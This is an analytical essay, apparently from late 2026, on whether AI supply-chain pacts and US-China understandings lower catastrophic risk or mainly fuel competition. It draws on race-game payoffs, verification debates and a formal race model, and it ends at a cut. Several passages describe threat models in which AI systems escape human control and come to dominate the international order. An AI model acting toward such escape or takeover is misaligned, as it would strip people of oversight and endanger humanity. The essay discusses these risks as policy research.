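# Does international cooperation on AI reduce catastrophic risk or mainly serve economic competition?

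## What the question is and how an answer could be tested

Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) through supply-chain pacts, joint scientific reports, summit declarations and understandings between heads of state. They give two main reasons. AI could cause a disaster that no country can prevent alone, and the countries that lead in AI stand to gain an economic and military advantage over the rest. An agreement made to serve one of these aims can undermine the other.

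In November 2026 the United States reached two very different agreements within four days. On November 15 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, as part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. China did not sign. The signatories committed to protecting the technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, quotes the Financial Times's description of the pact as an effort to "protect AI supply chains from China". On November 19, President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed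 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Shenzhen and San Francisco can't be sorted into safety and competition by their aims alone, because the question is which of them, if either, makes a disaster less likely. A pledge between rivals prevents nothing if it changes nobody's plans. A pact written to beat a competitor might prevent a disaster, for instance by giving its members enough of a lead to test their systems properly, but it might also frighten the competitor into hurrying. It is usually harder to find out how an agreement affected the risk than what a government wanted from it.

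### The risks and where they come from

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the collapse of major institutions. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A war that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. The distinction matters for judging agreements because a measure can lower one risk without changing the other.

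Loss of control is the most direct route to an existential disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a future in which AI systems far more intelligent than people escape human direction and end up at the top of the international order. Estimates of how likely this is are personal judgments and vary widely. In September 2026, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at 10%, and the analysts ABC News consulted disagreed about how likely that is (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

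Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses AI to do harm that once took rare expertise, such as making a biological weapon. The political scientist James Fearon regards this as a greater threat than war between major powers in his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The collection is about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks.

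The third route is war between states, and Fearon and Rendall's group disagree about it. Rendall's group argues that AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, makes it hard to tell who is stronger, and could lead a state to fear that its rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces in a single strike. Fearon doubts that any AI could make such a strike reliable, since the attacker could never rehearse it and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. Rendall's group answers that the fear alone might make governments quick to use force. That reply seems right as far as it goes, because a government acts on what it believes about the other side's weapons. An agreement could therefore reduce the danger of war by correcting false beliefs, even if it removed no weapons.

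This list leaves out slower harms, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The International AI Safety Report, a joint assessment by more than 100 experts, also covers these, and IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, lists them as systemic risks. Most of them would not be catastrophic as defined above, though a severe enough loss of autonomy would be.

### Why a race makes them worse

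In a deployment race, developers or states release AI systems sooner and with less testing because they fear that others will release first. The problem arises because whoever releases first keeps most of the profit or power, while everyone shares the danger from an untested system.

In an example with invented numbers, two developers each have a 50% chance of finishing first, which is worth 100 to the winner. By skipping some tests, one developer can raise its chance to 60%, but this adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each developer would lose 500. On average, the developer gains 10 and loses 5, so it skips the tests. The other developer faces the same choice and does the same. Their chances of winning are then back at 50%, the chance of disaster has risen by two points, and each is on average 10 worse off than if both had run the tests. People outside the race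 also face the added danger, but have no chance of winning the prize.

An agreement to keep the tests would leave both developers better off, but each would still gain by breaking it in secret. Their incentives also depend on how bad they think the disaster would be. If each had stood to lose more than 1,000 in the disaster, either would have kept the tests without an agreement. Two governments that both took extinction seriously and believed that haste made it more likely would have far less reason to race than two that thought the danger exaggerated.

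There are signs of this pressure in practice. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the collection on the AGI race, argues that commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. ABC News reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Anthropic still went ahead with the slowdown, and OpenAI took a similar step, so competition influences such decisions but does not determine them. Executives also have an interest in blaming a foreign rival for their own speed.

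Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, takes a different view of speed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous period is the long one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and misjudge them, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Her concern is mainly miscalculation between states, whereas Brundage also worries about accidents and misuse, so both could be right about different dangers. The editors point out that competitive pressure may itself discourage the openness her argument relies on.

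### Who signs, and what the agreement does

An allied agreement on AI, such as the San Francisco Declaration, is among states that already cooperate on security or trade, and it leaves out their main rival. A rival agreement is between states that compete for power, such as the United States and China. A universal agreement is open to every state, as the conventions on chemical and biological weapons are.

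Allied agreements have a practical basis, since no single country makes everything that AI requires. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that one country may have the expertise in chip design, another the manufacturing equipment and a third the harbour from which the finished chips leave. States that cooperate this way may form a bloc, which pools technology or supply chains and restricts outsiders' access to them, mostly through export controls. These are legal limits on selling technology to certain countries, and in AI they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Export controls were among the disputes that Trump and Xi left unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as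 trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The categories describe agreements better than countries. Science and Technology Daily cites a September 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that many middle powers are joining everything on offer instead of choosing sides. Some proposals also fit more than one category. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards. It would be selective, like an allied agreement, but could include rivals.

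An agreement's function matters as much as who signs it. An agreement can limit what the parties do, spread knowledge about safety, or pool resources for building AI, and many do more than one of these.

Limits bear most directly on a deployment race, but they are also the hardest to enforce because each party may gain by cheating. They depend on verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others comply. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI is harder to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe point out that civilian and military AI often function the same way and that states build them into the same systems, so a thorough inspection would expose military and commercial secrets that no government wants to reveal. The Shenzhen understanding would also be hard to verify. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge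 of military AI*. An outside observer would struggle to tell an officer who weighs a machine's advice from one who approves every recommendation within seconds.

Knowledge about safety is easier to share, since a country has good reason to want its rival's systems not to fail. The International AI Safety Report, for example, has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out an international research agenda that includes methods for assessing the risk of losing control. Neither document is binding. Sharing safety knowledge may also bring a system's release forward, because a technique that makes the system more reliable also makes it more useful.

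Pooling resources increases what members can build. Helberg was open about this at a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", as quoted in IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Whether this added capacity increases the danger depends on how members use it and how nonmembers respond.

The San Francisco Declaration shows how one text can serve both safety and competition. Its purpose is clearly competitive. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the wider initiative as a coalition to compete with China, and a speaker at a Hudson Institute event presented secure supply chains as one of three fronts in winning the AI race. But Times of Oman reports that the technologies the signatories promise to guard include both those whose theft by hostile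 actors could bring military advantage and those that could create "undue economic leverage". Better protection for a laboratory or a chip factory keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and preserves a commercial lead. If the same pact convinces Beijing that it must catch up whatever the consequences, it lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risk from racing. Answering the question therefore requires estimating the pact's net effect on risk, which can't be done by counting the clauses that mention safety.

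### What would count as evidence

An agreement reduces catastrophic risk if catastrophe is less likely with it than without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so every claim about its effect relies on a substitute, such as a similar group of states that did not sign or a government's plans from before the talks. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there is also no death toll to compare. Researchers have to rely on factors that plausibly affect the risk, such as how long developers spend on testing before a release or how fast a rival builds up its own capacity.

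Even a well-documented fact about export controls can mislead unless it is compared with what would have happened without them. Bessent said in November that Chinese firms had ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia may sell them under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Science and Technology Daily cites a June Associated Press report that US export controls had helped accelerate that industry's growth. Both sources have a side in the dispute, but more importantly, China might have built its chip industry at much the same pace without the controls. Judging the controls requires an estimate of that pace, which neither source gives.

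Treaties also pose a selection problem. States tend to sign agreements to do what they would have done anyway, so their compliance need not show that the treaty had an effect. This problem may apply to the Shenzhen understanding, since few leaders want to hand major military decisions to a machine, and Rendall and colleagues note that several nations had already given assurances about keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Ten years without an autonomous strike would therefore be weak evidence that the agreement had worked.

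A case would be more convincing if a party gave up something it had planned and wanted, and if records or a good comparison linked that sacrifice to the agreement. The same standard applies to the claim that a pact among allies makes a race worse. The evidence would have to show that the excluded rival sped up because of the pact, not just afterwards.

No single method meets this standard for AI. Formal models can show under what assumptions an agreement slows or quickens a race, but not which assumptions hold. In experiments, researchers can create the missing comparison by running the same contest with and without an agreement, though the stakes are small and the setting is artificial. War games put more experienced people into richer scenarios, but organisers can seldom repeat them often enough for a firm result. Statistics on past treaties cover many real decisions and are the most affected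 by the selection problem. Case histories are less affected where archives reveal what a government intended before it signed, but there are few of them, and nuclear weapons or chip-making machines resemble AI only in part. The texts of AI agreements show what the parties promised and whether anyone can check it. The parties' conduct since signing is the most direct evidence but also the scarcest, because in early December 2026 both the San Francisco Declaration and the Shenzhen understanding were less than a month old.

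## The two arguments and the objections to each

Some argue that agreements between allies allow more time for caution, while others argue that they frighten the rival into hurrying. Each argument depends on several premises, some much weaker than others.

### The case for agreements among allies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would grow isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union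 collapsed. He called the plan his current guess.

His main worry in 2024 was that autocracies would use AI to dominate other countries and their own citizens. In 2026 he explained more fully how a coalition might also make AI itself safer, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January) and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June). His argument needs four premises, though he doesn't number them.

*1. An agreement among allies leaves fewer separate competitors.*

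Two countries that share rules or build AI together have less reason to fear that the other will rush, but companies compete too. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, counted at least four American companies at the frontier of AI development: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A pact between governments doesn't affect the rivalry among these companies unless it also binds them. Amodei accepts this and wants a common legal framework for competition among companies in democracies, though he reports that US policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals. In July 2026, he and senior researchers at the other three companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

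Allies may also become competitors if they doubt that they can rely on the coalition's leader. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group describes how an export-control shutdown cut off every user of Anthropic's Fable 5 model when someone found a way around its safeguards days after launch. Rhodium says the backlash among middle powers strengthened the view that closed American models threaten their sovereignty. A pact that guaranteed access might persuade such countries not to build their own models, but it would do little to reassure them if Washington could still cut them off at will.

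*2. Common standards stop allies undercutting one another on safety.*

A government that requires thorough tests may worry that developers will move to a neighbouring country that doesn't. Requiring the same tests in both countries removes that worry. Amodei proposed in June 2026 that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Allies would coordinate these rules so that companies faced compatible standards and regulators learned from one another.

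This could work, but it doesn't require a bloc. The MIT researcher Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), points out that countries adopted safety standards for medicines and aircraft out of self-interest, and that their regulators later found it useful to share information and harmonise the rules. China could join a testing standard from the start, whereas a plan to share chips with members and deny them to adversaries has to exclude someone. Common standards can also be low if members settle for what the least strict of them will accept. If the rival doesn't run the tests, every month the coalition spends on them shortens the coalition's lead.

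*3. A secure lead over the rival gives time for caution.*

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that stopping AI is unrealistic because if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue and nobody could make them stop. But he says democracies could gain a few years by denying those countries chips and chip-making equipment, then use that time to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. In a hypothetical case, a coalition with a two-year lead could devote a year to extra testing and remain a year ahead, while a coalition with a three-month lead could not.

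The coalition might instead use its lead to go faster. The 2024 proposal included "scaling quickly", which Tegmark reads as technical language for racing to build AGI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree with Amodei about denying China chips, but conclude that the United States should develop AI as quickly as possible to keep its military edge. Goldstein and Salib explain why a leader might reason this way. Suppose that having AI 5% better than a rival's brings a 5% larger share of the world economy, but 10% better brings a 20% larger share. Each step ahead is then worth more than the last, so the leader has more reason to invest the further ahead it gets.

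AI that speeds up AI research could produce returns of this kind. Amodei expects such a feedback loop and fears that it could make a leader very hard to catch. This is his reason for getting ahead, but it also gives whoever is ahead a reason not to slow down. His call for a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that the head of a leading company can still favour caution, though a coalition of governments might not.

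Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, object that a large lead could start a war. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. A rival that believed this would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it. They see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war:

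- The rival doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the leader has no reason to race either.
- The leader hides its progress. The scale and energy use of the data centres make this unlikely.
- The rival holds off because it thinks it can still win. But then the race is close and the leader has no buffer to spend.

Anyone who expects such a large advantage has to answer this. A supporter of the coalition could hope for a smaller advantage, such as a lead of a year or two with systems that would not disarm anyone. But losing that contest would be less frightening, so there would be less reason to hurry.

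A lead can also be lost through theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies generally rank at two or three on a five-level security scale, where a company at level five could withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. If China could steal the coalition's best model, the coalition's lead would be shorter than its advantage in chips suggests.

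Tegmark doubts that a few years would be enough even if the lead were secure. He calls the competition a "suicide race" because he believes developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides lose if either finishes. He bases this forecast on his own knowledge of the research and on the lack of a public plan that he finds convincing. Amodei considers loss of control a real danger but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable, and neither he nor Tegmark can say how much time is needed.

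More time should still help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. People who favour speed reply that safety research needs advanced systems to study, so a slowdown delays that research too. That is partly true, but researchers would still have longer with each system, and legislators would have longer to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the extra time for legislators matters a great deal, because no technical advance will by itself produce a political settlement between the United States and China.

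*4. A united group can offer the rival terms worth accepting.*

Under Amodei's June 2026 plan, the coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit less similar countries that were willing to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Together, the members could offer a rival more, and withhold more, than any of them could alone.

The 2024 proposal required rivals to stop competing with democracies and accept their military superiority. Katzke and Futerman argue that the phrase "eternal 1991" gives the Chinese and Russian governments a clear reason to fear for their security. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) recommend that Washington instead reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to destabilise the Chinese government's authority, which might give Chinese leaders more room to take precautions. That reassurance would be hard to combine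 with Amodei's recommendation that democracies use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

Beijing would also have to believe that the coalition would keep its word. Once the coalition had overwhelming military superiority, nothing would force it to go on sharing the benefits. A rival that foresaw this might refuse the offer while it was still strong enough to do so.

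Sharing the benefits also has risks. Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. Dodge and Hochberg treat it as a warning, because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

Even a coalition that succeeded in all this could lose its own democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over fellow citizens as well as foreigners, which would make a coup far easier. Amodei shares the concern and wants democracies to rule out using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Courts and legislatures would have little opportunity to enforce such limits on a fast and secretive project.

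### The case that allied agreements speed up the race

*1. The excluded rival sees the bloc as a threat.*

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell whether others are preparing to attack or to defend. AI makes intentions very hard to read, because a coalition that buys a million chips to design medicines could also use them to plan an attack. It is less clear whether AI will make attack easier than defence.

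Brundage and Werner describe what Beijing might do if it came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. It might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, merge its AI companies into a single national champion, or build an enormous data centre faster than the United States could. It might also cut corners on safety. Writing in April 2025, they did not think Beijing saw AI that way yet.

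Supporters of a coalition reply that the rival would race anyway. An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much depends on whether that is true. Suppose the United States believes that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that China is 20% likely to build one if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares above all about its own survival will then build, because 10% is less than 20%. But this reasoning treats the 20% as fixed. If American restraint or an agreement cut it to 5%, holding back would be safer.

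The public evidence suggests that China is not in an all-out race for superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers gave away many frontier models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still did not see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and found that China was not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public.

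Some Chinese companies do have that kind of ambition. Rhodium Group reports that the founder of Zhipu AI used a July memo to recommit the company to pursuing AGI, and that DeepSeek shares the goal. A company's goal is not a national programme, but a government could adopt that goal quickly and might hide a programme it already had.

The word "race" also covers several contests. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole because it is a general-purpose technology, but they agree that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. A bloc could therefore speed up China's work on autonomous weapons without affecting its work on superintelligence, or the reverse.

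*2. Pooling chips, energy and talent speeds up development.*

Both sides largely accept this premise. Rhodium Group argues that no Western market can match China's combination of domestic demand and production capacity, and that allies can keep their lead only by pooling theirs. American dominance in advanced chips already depends on manufacturers and sole suppliers in Asia and Europe. Allies could also supply equipment to generate and transmit electricity, a major constraint on data centres outside China. Rhodium Group offers these facts as reasons to form a coalition, but they also imply that its members would build AI faster together than separately.

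How much the extra speed matters depends on which technologies advance faster. Much of what Rhodium Group wants allies to build together, such as mobile networks, batteries and industrial robots, has little to do with the most advanced AI models. A pact that directs chips and electricity to the largest training projects is more worrying. Unless its members also agree on tests, it removes practical limits on those projects without setting any new limits.

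Supporters can fairly reply that dependence on a rival is itself dangerous. China dominates the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, and could halt allied manufacturing by withholding them. A government that fears such a cut-off may give in to threats or act rashly in a crisis. New suppliers would reduce that danger even if they also helped the allies build AI faster. But two countries that no longer need each other's goods have one less reason to avoid conflict.

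*3. Exclusion drives the rival to self-sufficiency and removes the leverage.*

A threat to withhold chips works only while the other side needs them, and each year without them gives it more reason to make its own. Brundage and Werner judged that export controls had slowed China's efforts to catch up but had only delayed its development of very powerful AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted by making models that needed less computing power. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to becoming highly self-sufficient across the full range of AI technologies.

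Amodei's strategy, however, only needs the leverage to last until powerful AI is built. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's advantage in key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Amodei believes the critical period for building powerful AI will very likely come within the next several years, while China is still well behind in making advanced chips. If both are right, China will become self-sufficient too late to change the result. But if powerful AI takes fifteen years, the coalition will have used up its leverage early and given China a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict.

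*4. Commercial aims crowd out safety clauses.*

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a pattern in which every major power says it supports responsible AI, but governments postpone or weaken concrete limits because they believe they are in a race. American policy in 2025 gives this some support. Dodge and Hochberg recall that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later, the Commerce Department withdrew a rule on exporting AI technology, saying it would have stifled innovation.

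These episodes show a government that cared more about growth than safety, but they don't show that a pact caused this preference. Such a government would probably write weak safety rules even without one. The episodes also suggest that governments may build something different from what Amodei proposes. He wants testing and shared chips in the same package, and he complains that policymakers treat AI as an instrument of trade policy. A coalition that adopted the supply-chain part of his plan but dropped the testing would gain speed without the caution meant to justify it.

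Defenders of allied pacts can reply that safety knowledge can reach countries outside the pacts, whatever the pacts contain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several kinds of cooperation that don't require limits on AI, including joint work on safety techniques and on preventing severe misuse. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to fix security flaws in widely used open-source software, which would protect Chinese users along with everyone else.

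The same development can prompt both cooperation and competition. Rhodium Group reports that powerful hacking models have pushed Washington and Beijing towards a common approach to restricting the release of such models. The models have also led to calls for tighter controls on China.

### The case for agreements between rivals

Some critics think that agreements among allies don't address the main problem, because the most dangerous rivalry is between the United States and China. These critics have to explain why two rivals would keep an agreement that each could gain by breaking, and they answer that neither would gain.

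The usual view is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the example of the two developers who skip tests: each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead, in which a state does best to race if its rival races and to hold back if its rival holds back. The table below gives the payoffs to one state under three versions of the game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise it to allow for the risks of a race and the uncertain value of winning. Their numbers matter only for how they rank the outcomes.

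| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state needs little trust in its rival to justify holding back. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspectors would only have to make each side confident enough that the other was complying, and wouldn't have to catch every violation.

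The middle column is less favourable to restraint than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense. But with these payoffs, a state does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Their conclusion therefore needs two other claims they defend, that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They also mention that human extinction might be worse than domination by a rival. If so, a state might do better to hold back even if it knew its rival was racing, provided that two racers were more likely than one to cause a disaster.

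The authors chose the numbers in all these tables to fit their beliefs about the danger, so the tables are assumptions rather than findings. Katzke and Futerman defend theirs by arguing that AI powerful enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. They add that it would probably have to improve very fast to gain such an advantage, which would make it harder to control. That should worry anyone who wants to race for military reasons, but a government could accept all of it and still trust its own engineers to keep the AI under control. If either Beijing or Washington saw the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, the other could not safely assume that its rival would hold back.

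In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the economics of AI. They compare countries to Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Several countries can use the same AI model without using it up, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. This argument is convincing for medicine and trade, but less so for military power, where the aim is to be stronger than the other side.

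Goldstein and Salib argue for a truce even if no one would lose control of AI. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly race an opponent who is ten miles away, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. They therefore saw Chinese progress in early 2025 as a reason to cooperate, and proposed a joint US-Chinese laboratory with shared profits and control. If the laboratory had the world's best models, neither country would have to monitor everything the other did.

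This argument weakens as the gap grows, since a country with a long lead is like the runner near the finish. Allied agreements may therefore have a drawback that can be overlooked in the usual debate about provoking China. If a coalition gets far ahead, its members have less reason to make a deal with their rival. China would have more reason to want one, so a deal might still be possible, but on terms closer to those Amodei has in mind.

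Tegmark's alternative to the entente relies less on trust. He would let companies sell "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, if it met national safety standards. Before releasing AGI, developers would have to give numerical guarantees of safety, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such rules to protect itself, and then to press other countries to follow. Each would have to believe that AGI is too dangerous to release without those guarantees, even if the other might release it first.

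### The case that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject AI arms control with China altogether. They argue that China favours arms control because it intends to break the rules, knowing that the law will make American companies keep them. They also argue that China is behind in several important technologies, so a slower race would help it catch up.

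Dodge and Hochberg offer no direct evidence of what China plans to do about AI. They infer that it would cheat from its record on trade agreements, from German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and from Soviet conduct in the Cold War. China's weaker position doesn't show that it would cheat either, because an honest government that was behind would also want limits. If Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence would escape their control, they would gain nothing by building it in secret. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strongest if those leaders believe they could control it.

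Their doubts about verification are harder to answer. The same model can write a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design proteins without any change that an inspector could see. (They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this point.) Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They would limit only superintelligence projects, which they expect to need the largest data centres, whose construction other countries could observe from outside. They admit that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

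Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also assume that states distrust each other, but they reach the opposite conclusion to Dodge and Hochberg. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a group of states that capped the size of training projects and limited dangerous research. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust each other. Sceptics can still object that detecting a violation doesn't stop it. Germany's breaches of the Versailles treaty were known, as Dodge and Hochberg note, but the other powers lacked the will to act.

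Dodge and Hochberg's own strategy has a similar problem. They want Washington to deny China chips, cloud services and expertise, yet they describe serious gaps in the current controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men over the alleged diversion of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. A government that can't track chips well enough to verify a treaty will also struggle to keep them from China, so better tracking would help with both.

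The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) raises a more general doubt about whether the race can slow down at all. It quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require several leading laboratories in more than one country to agree. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, but it would involve far fewer parties than most treaties do.

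### The disputed facts

Part of the disagreement is about values. Evidence can't determine how large a risk of extinction is worth taking to avoid domination by a dictatorship. But the sides also make different factual assumptions, and changing one of these can reverse the conclusion.

- *How likely is loss of control, compared with lasting authoritarian rule?* A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay thought this was a crux of the dispute. The reader suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism the likelier outcome, and that many people who worry about AI risk believe the opposite.
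- *How large a lead would bring military dominance?* Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that being one step ahead might not be enough, and that a country might need AI many generations better than its rival's. They also cite work that links military strength to having large numbers of weapons, which better software can't supply overnight. If dominance is that hard to achieve, both the hope behind the entente and the fear it inspires are exaggerated.
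- *Does a leader spend its lead on safety?* Amodei's case for a buffer fails if leaders usually speed up.
- *Does China's pace depend on what the United States and its allies do?* Chinese budgets and plans from before and after a new pact would be the best evidence. If they barely changed, the security dilemma would matter less than critics think, but so would any hope of slowing China through restraint.
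- *Will dangerous AI arrive before China can make enough advanced chips?* The coalition's leverage is most useful if it does. Forecasts of both dates are uncertain, so this is a weak foundation for either argument.
- *Could a country hide a project large enough to matter?* Agreements between rivals depend heavily on the answer, which may change as AI training becomes more efficient.
- *Do safety commitments survive in agreements that governments sign for commercial reasons?* Even where the text contains such a commitment, researchers would have to find a developer that delayed or changed a system because of it.

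## What formal models of technology races show

The arguments for and against allied agreements both depend on how competitors would respond. Mathematical models can reveal unstated premises in either argument.

### A race in which nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. It works as follows:

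1. Each team receives a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, because precautions cost speed. Ranking the teams by capability plus risk taken, *c* + (1 − *s*), gives the same winner.
4. The winner's system works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

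A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's system works, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *m* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *m* is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest if the weakest takes no precautions and the strongest takes all of them.

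Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then face the same choice and make it in the same way, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, there are two effects:

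- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*m*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the team gains *εse*/*m*.
- If it would have won anyway, its system is now more likely to fail. That costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams cut precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when *se*/*m* = 1/*n*. The equilibrium safety level is therefore

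*s* = *m*/(*ne*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This matches the result in the paper. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Since *n* and *e* appear only as a product, doubling the number of competitors is exactly as dangerous as doubling their enmity.

### Four teams or two blocs

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They don't consider a merger that makes the remaining competitors more hostile, or apply the model to blocs of states, but their formula is easy to extend to that case.

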